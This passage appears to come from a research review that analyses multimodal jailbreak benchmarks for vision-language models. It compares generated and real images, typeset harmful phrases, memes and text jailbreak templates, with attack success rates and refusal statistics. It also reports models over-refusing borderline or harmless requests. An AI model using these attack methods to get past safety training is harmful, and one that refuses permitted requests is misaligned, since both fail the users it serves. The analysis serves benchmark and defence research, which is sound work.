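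This is evidence that style and layout can mislead a classifier when the content stays the same. But the sample was only 17 images, and since the classifiers had been right about every original, their accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The painted versions had also passed through a generator, so they may carry other traces of it. The grids are better evidence on this point, because rearranging a photograph doesn't require a generator. They suggest that part of the "generated image" problem in UnsafeBench comes from unusual layouts, so a photo collage or a page of thumbnails could cause it too.

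The style gap in UnsafeBench is probably larger than in most jailbreak test sets. Lexica contains images that people chose to make and publish, including a lot of art. MM-SafetyBench uses prompts for single photos, so its pictures should be closer to photographs in style.

### Position in the encoder's embedding space

An image encoder produces vectors, also called embeddings, that are close together for pictures it treats as similar. If the embeddings of photographs and generated pictures fall in different regions, the language model that receives them gets different input even when both pictures show the same scene.

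Xu and colleagues measured this with encoders that place images and text in the same space. They subtracted the vector for the words "a real image" from the vector for "an AI-generated image" and scored each picture by how far it lay in the resulting direction:

```
w = text("an AI-generated image") − text("a real image")
score(picture) = image vector · w
```

With CLIP, a 2021 encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the scores hardly separated generated images from real ones. The average generated image scored only 0.3 standard deviations above the average real one. The gap was 2.1 standard deviations for PE-Core and 2.4 for MoE-ViE, both newer encoders. In a random pair of one generated and one real image, the generated one scores higher about 56 percent of the time with CLIP and about 96 percent with PE-Core, compared with 50 percent by chance.

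Two other groups found similar differences. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, used the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" to sort images from social media and other uncontrolled sources. Without further training, Perception Encoder, the family to which PE-Core belongs, sorted 86.5 percent correctly, and MoE-ViE sorted 91.6 percent correctly. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained a simple classifier on each encoder's vectors, using pictures from one version of Stable Diffusion, and tested it on images from similar uncontrolled sources. Accuracy rose from 65 percent with MetaCLIP to 84 percent with its successor, MetaCLIP 2, and from 64 percent with DINOv2 to 94 percent with DINOv3.

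Zhou and colleagues think newer encoders learned the difference because the web now contains many generated images, often with captions that identify them as generated. Links to two large sites for generated pictures multiplied from 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it by training the same encoder with and without generated images.

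These results for CLIP seem to conflict with UnsafeBench, in which Qu, Shen and colleagues plotted CLIP vectors and found real and generated images in separate areas. The most likely reason is that its real and generated sets also differed in style and subject. CLIP could separate web photographs from fantasy paintings without representing whether an image was generated.

The newer encoders also mix an image's origin with other properties. Xu and colleagues found that real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages all scored closer to "AI-generated" than real photographs did, by 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations. Human-made 3D renders scored almost as high as generated images. An encoder like MoE-ViE may therefore treat a screenshot as closer, in some respects, to a generated picture than to a photograph, so a test set of photographs isn't necessarily a good stand-in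 for other natural images.

The first MM-SafetyBench results came from models such as LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder barely associated pictures with being AI-generated. A newer encoder may give a model a much stronger signal of a picture's origin. Some VLMs can also report the origin when asked. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 VLMs on real portraits and counterparts made with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. The strongest models did better than the young adults who had judged the same pictures. But the models were asked directly about the portraits' origin and given four labelled examples. It is still unclear whether a VLM uses this information when a user asks about something else, and whether it affects refusals.

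### Does the picture show what it was meant to show?

An image generator can fail to depict the subject described in its prompt, whereas a photograph selected for a test already shows its subject. Such failures seem common, since a large share of the Lexica images were unclassifiable and a later audit found most regenerated MM-SafetyBench pictures ambiguous.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, took extensive steps to prevent such failures when generating copies of real photographs with the same content. GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected and shortened the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then made several candidates from the text. The researchers used software to identify the objects in each candidate and discarded pictures with extra or missing objects. From the rest, they chose pictures that closely resembled the original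 photograph and matched its annotations. People who build jailbreak test sets usually turn a key phrase directly into a picture, with far fewer safeguards.

A generator's safety filter may also block the pictures a test needs. Qu, Shen and colleagues describe the filter in Stable Diffusion, which compares the CLIP vector of a finished picture with those of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. They match this filter to only one of their 11 categories, sexual content, so it should do little to stop pictures of weapons, drugs or hate symbols. Someone who runs the open model can also switch the filter off. Companies that offer generators online can enforce much wider rules, which their customers can't remove.

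The Stable Diffusion filter is also inaccurate. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the human labels on 59.0 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for a classifier from the earlier Unsafe Diffusion project and 89.2 percent for the Moderation API service. The low figure makes sense if many of the unsafe images were not sexual, since the filter doesn't check for other harms.

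Even without a filter, a risky prompt often produces a harmless picture. Qu, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberately misleading prompts had a 16 to 51 percent chance of producing unsafe images. Zheng and colleagues had similar trouble when they synthesized risky images for USB. Nobody seems to have measured how many prompts builders of jailbreak test sets lose to filters. Dropping the failures leaves a set with too few of the subjects that generators avoid, while keeping them leaves some items with pictures that are milder than their labels suggest.

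### Hallucination on generated images

Studies of hallucination, where a VLM describes something that isn't in the image, come closer to measuring how well models interpret generated pictures, but their results are mixed.

Gao and colleagues tested five older VLMs on their matched photographs and copies, using questions from two existing benchmarks, POPE and AMBER. On one set of POPE questions, which ask whether a particular object is present, LLaVA-1.5 answered 90.0 percent correctly with the photographs and 84.4 percent with the copies. When it described the AMBER images freely, its rate of hallucinated objects rose from 7.2 percent with the photographs to 12.1 percent with the copies. The models also did better with the photographs in most of the other comparisons, though some gaps were tiny and a few were reversed.

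Gao and colleagues argue that the models respond to something in generated images other than their meaning. It is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that some generated copies lost small objects despite the filtering. The questions and correct answers were written for the photographs, so a model that correctly answered "no" about a lost object would be marked wrong. The results fit this explanation fairly well. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL answered "yes" less often about the copies, and all the models' descriptions of the copies included fewer of the annotated objects. Qwen-VL did better on the copies than on the photographs for AMBER questions about objects that were never in the image, where "no" is always correct.

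They also examined whether the connector between the image encoder and the language model caused the gap between photographs and copies. Models with a Q-former, a common type of connector, showed a larger gap than models without one. However, the versions they compared also had different language models, so the connector may not be responsible.

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) found a small difference in the opposite direction. Its evaluation set of trick questions has 217 entries with real images and 391 with generated ones. Most models did slightly better on the generated images. GPT-4o, for example, got 68.8 percent right on generated images and 66.9 percent on real ones, according to human raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception, with 74.7 percent on generated images and 78.7 percent on real ones. The images and questions differ between the two groups, so the images'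 origin may not explain either gap.

Across models, HaloQuest scores on generated and real images had a correlation of 0.97. Wang, Bingham and colleagues take this as a sign that synthetic images can measure a model's ability accurately. It is good evidence that the two sets of images rank models in much the same order, at least when the models range from very weak to strong. But the scores aren't interchangeable, since BEiT-3, a small model, got 41.2 percent on generated images and only 26.3 percent on real ones. A jailbreak test that uses generated images could likewise rank models correctly and still give the wrong attack success rate for each of them.

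The most recent comparison found almost no difference in how often models hallucinate. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from six VLMs to 750 questions about generated images and 750 about other images. At least one hallucinated word appeared in 58.0 percent of the answers about generated images and 56.1 percent of the others. The two groups contain different mixes of questions, which could easily account for the roughly two-point difference.

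*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Common-O Bench*, which tests whether models can identify the objects that appear in both of two images. About 45 percent of its 10,500 examples use new photographs that the team took, and the rest use synthetic scenes. Models generally did worse on the synthetic scenes, though the gap was smaller for weaker models. These scenes come from Unreal Engine, a video game engine, not a diffusion model. They place objects on unusual surfaces such as green marble and change their relative sizes, so a rubber duck can be as big as a remote control. Ross and colleagues suggest that this variety, along with a mismatch with the models' training data, may explain the difficulty. The results show that unfamiliar synthetic scenes can be hard for models to interpret, but they provide little evidence about realistic pictures from a diffusion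 model such as Stable Diffusion.

### From reading an image to answering a harmful request

A model that misreads generated pictures could be more or less vulnerable to a jailbreak, depending on what the picture does in the test. In MM-SafetyBench, the picture replaces the key phrase, so a model that misreads the picture can't give much harmful help. In other tests, the typed question sounds harmless and the picture reveals the danger, so a model that misreads the picture has no basis for refusing.

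Recognizing unsafe content doesn't guarantee a refusal. In UnsafeBench, LLaVA-1.5 identified unsafe content better in generated images than in real ones, but Liu and colleagues found that the same model hardly ever refused the questions in MM-SafetyBench. UnsafeBench's results don't fully separate recognition from refusal in VLMs, because Qu, Shen and colleagues counted a refusal to classify an image as a verdict of "unsafe".

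To show that a picture's origin affects jailbreaks, researchers would need to compare photographs with generated pictures of the same things, matched for file format, size and style. People would need to confirm that both pictures in each pair show the subject equally clearly. Researchers would also need to report the refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. They would have to test models with different image encoders, since a result for LLaVA-1.5 may not hold for a model whose encoder clearly separates generated pictures from photographs.

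## What do test sets made of real images find?

Three test sets made of real images include some comparison with synthetic images, although none meets all of those conditions. In MemeSafetyBench, memes drew out more harmful answers than synthetic images did. NatureMMJail uses pictures from Google Images, which succeeded less often than a baseline with generated images. VLSU takes its images from a web crawl, and its paper presents it as harder than older test sets. In all three, an AI model wrote the requests to fit the images, so only the images are natural.

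### MemeSafetyBench

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, built MemeSafetyBench because most safety tests used images that ordinary users rarely send. They took memes from nine public research datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them into ten categories of harm and a harmless group, and to pick five keywords for each meme. They then gave GPT-4o each meme with its category and keywords, and had it write requests for predefined tasks in that category, such as writing a scam email or a fake news story. After they checked the requests automatically and removed near-duplicates, the set had 50,430 requests, of which 46,599 were harmful and 3,831 harmless.

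About 30,000 of the harmful requests, or 64 percent, ask for toxic language and hate speech, compared with 207 for fraud and 87 for private information. The imbalance is probably because researchers collected several of the source datasets to study hateful, offensive or misogynistic memes. An average over the whole set therefore mainly measures whether a model will write hateful posts and comments.

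Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o not to mention the meme in the requests. The typed message therefore contains the whole request, and the meme only adds context. In MM-SafetyBench, by contrast, the image supplies the key phrase. The MemeSafetyBench design lets researchers send exactly the same request with and without the image.

The experiment used 14 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. WildGuard, a moderation model that reads only text, judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Adding the meme raised the share of harmful answers for all 14 models, by 7 to 44 percentage points. The share rose from 31.1 to 75.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 1.9 to 8.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the safest of the models. This is good evidence that attaching a relevant meme makes these models less safe. It doesn't show that memes have a greater effect than other images,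 because the experiment included no other images.

The harmful-response rate also counts harmful answers that don't do what the user asked. In one example, a small InternVL model spoke in favour of self-harm but didn't write the requested forum post. GPT-4o-mini judged separately whether each answer completed the task. Averaged over the 14 models, the meme raised the harmful-response rate by 21.6 points but task completion by only 8.3. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, harmful answers rose from 30.0 to 70.5 percent while completion rose from 11.7 to 17.2 percent.

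One person checked GPT-4o-mini's completion judgments on 390 answers and agreed with 93 percent of them. The main finding depends on WildGuard's judgments, but Lee and colleagues don't report a similar check of those.

### Memes compared with synthetic images

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave five of the models the same 514 harmful requests with no image, with a meme, and with each of MM-SafetyBench's three image types. They also ran a two-turn version, first asking the model to describe the image and then sending the harmful request. The table shows averages over the five models, in percent.

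| Image | Harmful answers, single turn | Refusals, single turn | Harmful answers, after describing the image | Refusals, after describing the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 54.6 | – | – |
| Typeset | 48.3 | 39.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |
| Generated (Stable Diffusion) | 51.2 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Generated and typeset combined | 54.2 | 31.3 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| Meme | 59.0 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 37.3 |

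Lee and colleagues conclude that memes get past safety training more effectively than the synthetic images common in benchmarks, and that existing tests may therefore underestimate real weaknesses.

However, the comparison favours the memes, because GPT-4o had written each request for the particular meme that accompanied it. For the synthetic conditions, Lee and colleagues chose categories that correspond to MM-SafetyBench scenarios and drew an image at random for each request. For example, a request for a fake news story about a new virus would appear in the meme condition with the virus joke that inspired it. In the synthetic conditions, it would appear with an image that MM-SafetyBench's builders made for a different question, which would at best match the request's general subject.

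That difference could easily account for the 4.8 points between memes and combined images. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of the request fixed and made the image unrelated to it, which lowered attack success on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by about 12 points. Lee and colleagues used different attacks and models, so this figure can't be used to correct their meme result, but it shows that an image's relevance can have a larger effect than the one they attribute to memes.

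The random pairing also kept the typeset images from filling a gap in the typed question, as they usually do. The typed request was already complete, and the image showed a phrase from some other question. This probably explains why typeset images had the weakest effect of the four image types, whereas in MM-SafetyBench's own results for LLaVA-1.5 they had a far stronger effect than diffusion pictures. The 48.3 percent in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how these five models would do on MM-SafetyBench.

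The experiment gives better evidence about the effect of adding an image. A randomly drawn combined image raised the rate of harmful answers by 22.6 points over no image, so most of the rise seen with memes also occurred with a synthetic image that nobody had matched to the request. Lee and colleagues didn't test a neutral picture, such as a landscape, so it isn't clear whether the image needs a harmful theme to have this effect.

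The results for individual models are less consistent than the averages. Memes had the highest single-turn rate on four of the five models, 3.3 to 8.8 points above the next image type. On the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they tied with combined images at 60.1 percent. Each rate is based on 514 requests, so sampling error alone is about four points either way.

When the models described the image first, the average lead of memes over combined images shrank to half a point. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, memes then produced fewer harmful answers than any of the synthetic types. The average rate of harmful answers fell for every image type, by 12 points for memes but only 3 for typeset images. Lee and colleagues suggest that the context of a conversation helps prevent harmful answers. A more specific possibility is that describing a picture puts its content into words, where a model's safety training works best.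 A typeset image already consists of words, so describing it would change less. The experiment can't test either idea properly, because it had no two-turn condition without an image.

Memes are also unusual natural images. Most are pictures with printed captions, so their layout is closer to MM-SafetyBench's combined images than to ordinary photographs. Lee and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to personal photographs, scanned documents or screenshots. Their memes come mostly from English-speaking internet culture, and the jokes in them may date quickly.

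### NatureMMJail and its audit of generated pictures

Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built MM-SafetyBench) introduced NatureMMJail in *Dressed in Authority*. The set covers 32 scenarios in five categories: cybercrime, dangerous substances, identity discrimination, property offences and violence. GPT-4.1 wrote ten harmful requests for each picture. For example, a photograph of a morphine label is paired with a request about making the drug illegally.

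Their argument for web pictures relies heavily on the audit in which GPT-4.1 judged 70.2 percent of regenerated MM-SafetyBench pictures ambiguous. If a jailbreak fails on an ambiguous picture, that is little evidence of good safety training. Ambiguity is a serious problem for items with only a diffusion picture, but it matters much less for the combined images, which also show the missing phrase as text.

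The figure is hard to apply to the original benchmark because its pictures came from a weaker diffusion model and may well be even less clear. However, some phrases can't be shown clearly in any picture. MM-SafetyBench includes questions about political lobbying and financial advice, and a photograph of two people at a desk would be as ambiguous as a generated picture of the same scene.

Liu and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for their own web pictures, so the audit can't show that the web pictures are clearer. A photograph of a morphine label could accompany a question about dosage or hospital storage, and only the text beside it makes it part of a harmful request. The web pictures have an advantage because GPT-4.1 wrote the requests to fit them, but someone building a test set could do the same with generated pictures by writing each request after generating the picture.

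### Web pictures compared with a generated-image baseline

Liu and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random, 100 from each category, and sent them unmodified to the newer models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. As a baseline, they expressed the same intents using MM-SafetyBench's method, with generated images. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The GPT-4o row covers the full set of 2,500 pairs, and its figure for unmodified pairs is an unweighted average of the five published category rates.

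| Model | Unmodified web picture and request | Generated-image baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 16.1 |

The baseline succeeded more often on all four models, the opposite of the meme result. The size of the gap is uncertain for some models. The difference could easily be chance on GPT-5.1 (38 successes against 27, out of 500) but is very unlikely to be on Gemini 3 (79 against 39). Because ten requests share each picture, the 500 pairs contain less independent information than 500 pairs with separate pictures would.

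The averages combine topics with very different rates of harmful answers. Grok 4.1 gave 93 harmful answers to unmodified pairs, 47 of them to the 100 pairs on identity discrimination. In the other four categories, it gave harmful answers to 11.5 percent of pairs. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to only 4 percent of the discrimination pairs, and Gemini 3 to 3 percent. Companies' limits on such content can therefore affect an average more than the choice of image does.

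The baseline also differed from the unmodified pairs in much more than the image. Liu and colleagues converted each picture and request into a text description, then applied the strongest version of the MM-SafetyBench method, a combined image with a reworded message, which moved the harmful phrase from the typed message into the image. In the unmodified pairs, GPT-4.1 had written the requests to show clear malicious intent, and the models received them as typed text, which safety training covers best.

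The baseline's lead in NatureMMJail is weak evidence that a generated picture is more dangerous than a photograph, because moving the harmful words out of the typed message could account for the whole gap. Typeset phrases also accounted for nearly all of the increase in LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench.

Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same requests without an image, so it isn't clear whether the photographs made the models more or less willing to answer. If GPT-5.1 would also have answered 5 percent of the requests as text alone, the photographs had no effect, but if it would have answered only 1 percent, they had a large effect.

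The paper's own attack, which presents the same pictures and requests differently, succeeded on 60 to 64 percent of the 500 pairs. Low rates for unmodified pairs therefore don't mean that a model is safe with real photographs.

### Why did memes and web pictures give opposite results?

Both results could come from models that respond the same way to real and synthetic images, because each result went in the direction its design favoured. Lee and colleagues kept the typed request fixed but used synthetic images that matched it poorly, which put synthetic images at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues used synthetic images that matched well and also moved the harmful phrase from the typed text into the image, which gave synthetic images an advantage.

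The absolute rates aren't comparable either. Memes drew harmful answers to 59 percent of requests and web pictures to between 5 and 19 percent, but this doesn't show that memes are more dangerous than photographs. Lee and colleagues ran their image comparison on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues tested commercial models from three large companies. The two studies also used different judges, topics and definitions of success. Lee and colleagues counted any harmful answer, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only answers that achieved the harmful intent.

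### How VLSU was built

VLSU tests whether models recognize harm, including harm that appears only when an image and a text come together. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, give the example of a picture of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither part is alarming alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. The researchers, who work at Apple, built the set in four stages:

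1. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote short search phrases for 15 categories of harm. Some were meant to find harmful images, and others harmless images that someone could ask a harmful question about.
2. The researchers used these phrases to search 3.6 billion public web images, and removed duplicates so that no image appears twice.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro saw each image and wrote a short question or instruction about it, at a chosen level of severity.
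4. GPT-4o helped to filter the pairs down to about 10,000. Trained annotators then labelled the text alone and the combination, with three people on most items, while one of the researchers labelled the images.

The final set has 8,187 image-text pairs. Each pair has three labels, one for the image, one for the text and one for the combination, and each label is safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline items touch on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a question about the history of a genocide. By the combined label, 2,186 pairs are safe, 3,312 are borderline and 2,689 are unsafe.

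VLSU's human labels give it an advantage over MemeSafetyBench and NatureMMJail, where AI models labeled the meaning of each image. VLSU's annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Palaskar and colleagues chose real images partly to stop models from exploiting artefacts in synthetic ones. They didn't test whether models exploit such artefacts, which would have required generated versions of the same scenes.

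### Is VLSU harder than older test sets?

Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 models to classify VLSU's pairs as safe or unsafe, counting borderline pairs as safe. They compared the results with those on three older sets, MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and MSTS. The best F1 scores on the older sets were above 95 percent, while the best on VLSU was 74.6 percent. They conclude that VLSU is harder and exposes failures the older sets miss.

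The F1 scores don't support a direct comparison, because the older sets contain only unsafe items. A model can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so FP in the F1 formula is always zero, and F1 depends only on recall, the share of unsafe items that the model catches:

```
r  = TP / (TP + FN)
F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2r / (1 + r)    when FP = 0
```

The published figures fit this formula to within about 0.1 points for all 17 models on each of the three older sets. For example, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 54.4 percent on MM-SafetyBench, and accuracy equals recall when every item is unsafe. The formula gives an F1 of 70.5 percent, and the published value is 70.4.

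A model that answered "unsafe" to everything would score 100 percent on the older sets. On VLSU, the same model would get an F1 of 49.4 percent, because two thirds of the pairs are safe or borderline. The drop in the best scores could come entirely from adding items that a model shouldn't flag.

Ten of the 17 models are more accurate on VLSU than on MM-SafetyBench. GPT-5 gets 81.6 percent on VLSU and 54.4 percent on MM-SafetyBench. But accuracy isn't a fair comparison either, since a model that answered "safe" to everything would get 67 percent on VLSU and zero on the older sets.

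Comparing recall avoids both problems. Palaskar and colleagues don't publish recall for VLSU, but accuracy and F1 together determine it, assuming that F1 refers to the unsafe class as it does on the older sets:

```
TP = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))
```

GPT-5 made about 1,506 errors on the 8,187 pairs. With an F1 of 0.746, it must have caught about 2,212 of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, or 82 percent. The table shows the results of this calculation for six models, in percent.

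| Model | Unsafe items caught, MM-SafetyBench | Unsafe pairs caught, VLSU | Safe or borderline pairs flagged, VLSU | F1, VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4 | 82 | 19 | 74.6 |
| o1 | 49.1 | 62 | 7 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 81 | 27 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.6 | 77 | 33 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 92 | 72 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.1V | 95.7 | 97 | 87 | 51.9 |

Sixteen of the 17 models caught a larger share of the unsafe items on VLSU than on MM-SafetyBench. The exception, GPT-4o, scored about two points lower on VLSU. By this measure, VLSU's unsafe pairs are easier to recognize. VLSU is harder only because it also penalizes false alarms, which is useful. GLM-4.1V looks excellent on MM-SafetyBench, but on VLSU it flagged 87 percent of the pairs it should have let through, including harmless ones.

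The text is a more likely explanation for this result than models recognizing harm more easily in real images. In VLSU, human annotators rated 2,401 texts unsafe without the image, and a pair with an unsafe text always counts as unsafe. So in 89 percent of the unsafe pairs, a model could find the harm without looking at the picture. By contrast, MM-SafetyBench removed the harmful phrase from the typed question, and VLSBench removed text that looked unsafe.

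The labels in MM-SafetyBench may also lower recall. Palaskar and colleagues asked the models whether the content was "unsafe, harmful, or malicious", and a model could reasonably answer no when the content was a question about financial advice or political lobbying. MM-SafetyBench scores answers to such questions by special rules, but those rules don't make the questions themselves harmful.

The older sets also aren't all synthetic. Palaskar and colleagues describe MM-SafetyBench as synthetic and VLSBench as 67 percent synthetic, but they list the images in MSTS as new, like VLSU's. Even if VLSU had turned out to be harder than all three, the images' origin wouldn't have been an obvious explanation.

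### What VLSU shows about joint understanding

Palaskar and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that models struggle to combine an image with a text. When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models chose the correct label out of three about 90 percent of the time. When the image and text were each safe alone but unsafe together, as in the rooftop example, accuracy was between 20 and 55 percent. In about a third of all errors on combinations, the model had correctly judged the image and the text when it saw each alone.

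The lowest of these figures are probably based on few items. The paper's table of annotator agreement has 126 pairs of ratings for combinations where both parts are safe but the whole is unsafe. With three annotators on most items, that suggests only about 45 items out of 8,187. The weakness may well be real, but the exact accuracy is uncertain, and detecting differences between models on this pattern would take far more data.

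The human benchmark is also somewhat inflated. Palaskar and colleagues report an F1 of 91 percent for people and 74.6 percent for the best models, but they calculated the human score by comparing each annotator with a majority label that included that annotator's own vote. An independent group of people would probably score lower, though probably still higher than the best models.

### Classification is not jailbreaking

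Most of VLSU's results measure how well models label content when asked to, but a model that recognizes harm may not refuse. Palaskar and colleagues tested the answers of only two models, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using one instruction that stressed harmlessness and another that stressed helpfulness. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

Under the harmlessness instruction, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8 percent of the unsafe pairs, but also 62.4 percent of the borderline ones, which it should have answered. Under the helpfulness instruction, these rates fell to 53.9 and 10.4 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's refusals of unsafe pairs fell from 71.2 to 57.5 percent, but its refusals of safe pairs rose from 12.9 to 22.7 percent. With the same images and questions, changing the instruction changed Gemini 1.5's refusal rate on unsafe pairs by 37 points. The largest average difference between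 image types in the single-turn meme experiment was 13 points, so a difference in instructions between two test sets could easily be mistaken for an effect of their images.

These refusal rates can't be converted into attack success rates, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, a model may offer support and a helpline to a person who hints at suicide. Palaskar and colleagues also ran the refusal test only on their own real images, without a synthetic counterpart. Researchers could use VLSU's unsafe pairs for a jailbreak test by judging whether the answers are harmful. But the text alone is unsafe in most of the pairs, so such a test would mainly measure how models handle harmful text with a photograph attached.

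## Does the origin of an image matter, or its meaning?

Comparisons between generated pictures and photographs often mix the effects of origin and meaning. Separating these effects requires changing either the origin or the meaning while keeping the other fixed.

### The two-by-two design

An image can be natural or generated, and relevant or unrelated to the request. Each letter in the grid below stands for the attack success rate a model would have with that kind of image if the text stayed the same.

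| | Relevant | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A | B |
| Generated | C | D |

A − B and C − D measure the effect of meaning, because origin stays fixed. C − A and D − B measure the effect of origin, because relevance stays fixed. Several studies have only relevant generated pictures and unrelated photographs, and the difference between these combines both effects:

```
C − B = (C − A) + (A − B)
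         origin    meaning
```

Suppose C is 10 points higher than B. Meaning could account for all 10 points, or it could add 15 while generated pictures are 5 points less effective than photographs of the same thing. A researcher has to measure A or D as well to know which is true. Measuring both would also show whether origin matters more for relevant pictures than for unrelated ones. It plausibly does, because depicting a subject badly makes a picture less effective mainly when the subject matters.

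### Four images for each text jailbreak

In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreaks written for text-only models also work on VLMs. They applied known text jailbreaks to 2,000 harmful requests to produce 89,940 prompts, tried these on eight text-only models, and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each of these prompts separately with four images: a blank one, random noise, a photograph from ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), and a picture that Stable Diffusion made from the prompt's keywords. They tested the resulting 20,000 pairs, which make up most of the test set JailBreakV-28K, on ten open VLMs.

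The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the ten VLMs. "Template" prompts insert the request into a ready-made jailbreak text or add a computed string to the request, and "persuasion" prompts reword it as a persuasive appeal.

| Image | All 5,000 prompts | Template prompts | Persuasion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 57.3 | 58.9 | 36.3 |
| Noise | 56.8 | 58.5 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet photograph | 54.3 | 56.1 | 29.2 |
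| Generated from keywords | 57.6 | 59.1 | 36.6 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks are effective regardless of the image. This fairly describes the prompts they tested, but the selection of prompts made the result likely. Every prompt had already worked on text-only models, some of which are the language models inside the VLMs they tested, so an image could add little.

The selection matters less for the persuasion prompts, which succeed less often and so leave more room for the image to affect the result. With these prompts, generated pictures beat photographs by 7.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for template prompts. Judging from how the published subtotals combine, persuasion prompts make up only about 7 percent of the set, so they hardly affect the overall averages.

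Jailbreaks were more effective with the generated pictures than with the photographs on all ten models. But the blank image did about as well as the generated pictures, and better than the photographs on nine of the ten models. This suggests that the photographs made the jailbreaks slightly less effective, rather than that generated or relevant pictures are more dangerous. A model might, for example, describe an unrelated photograph instead of following the prompt. Luo and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so it isn't clear whether this happened or the models refused more often.

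The remaining 8,000 items use FigStep's and MM-SafetyBench's methods. Attacks that paired Stable Diffusion pictures with MM-SafetyBench-style questions succeeded 6.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 57.6 percent for attacks that paired the same kind of picture with a text jailbreak. The requests also differ, so this isn't a matched comparison. But both sets of pictures were generated, so their synthetic origin can't explain the 51-point gap.

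### What any image does

A model may also react to the presence of an image, whatever it shows. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, using 17 open models. They ran five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, each as text alone, with a white canvas, and with unrelated everyday photographs.

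To summarize both sets of requests in one number, they borrowed a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines decide between two alternatives:

```
c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))
shift = c(text only) − c(with image)
```

H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests, respectively, that the model refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A positive shift means the model refuses more when an image is present. For example, the white canvas raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 40.0 to 74.1 percent on harmless requests and from 90.1 to 96.8 percent on harmful ones. Its c fell from −0.52 to −1.25, a shift of 0.73.

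The white canvas clearly changed refusals in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. A photograph had nearly the same effect. Across the settings, its shifts correlated with the canvas's at 0.97 when Zhang and colleagues used one fixed photograph and at 0.93 when they rotated through twenty. They also tested neutral filler text as long as the image input. In 15 settings they could compare it with a clear shift from the canvas, and in 11 of those the text didn't reproduce the shift.

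These opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Over all 22 settings, the models refused 85.6 percent of the harmful requests as text alone and 82.9 percent with the canvas. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, however, the rate fell from 61.8 to 29.3 percent. Most of the difference between that model's text-only score and its score on a set of photographs would come simply from adding an image.

A few weeks earlier, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". Its test set, VISAFE-EVAL, pairs 472 harmful requests with several kinds of image. On average, the ten models tested refused 92.6 percent of the requests as text alone, 92.5 percent with a blank image, 95.0 percent with a harmless photograph from COCO, and 90.9 percent with a generated picture of the harmful subject.

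Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, which seems too strong. In VISAFE-EVAL, replacing the harmful request with a harmless one lowered the average refusal rate from over 90 percent to under 3 percent, so the text clearly matters most. But Zhang and colleagues are right that the image can matter a lot for a particular model. VISAFE-EVAL is also poorly suited to detecting a rise in refusals, because most of the models tested already refused over 90 percent of the harmful requests.

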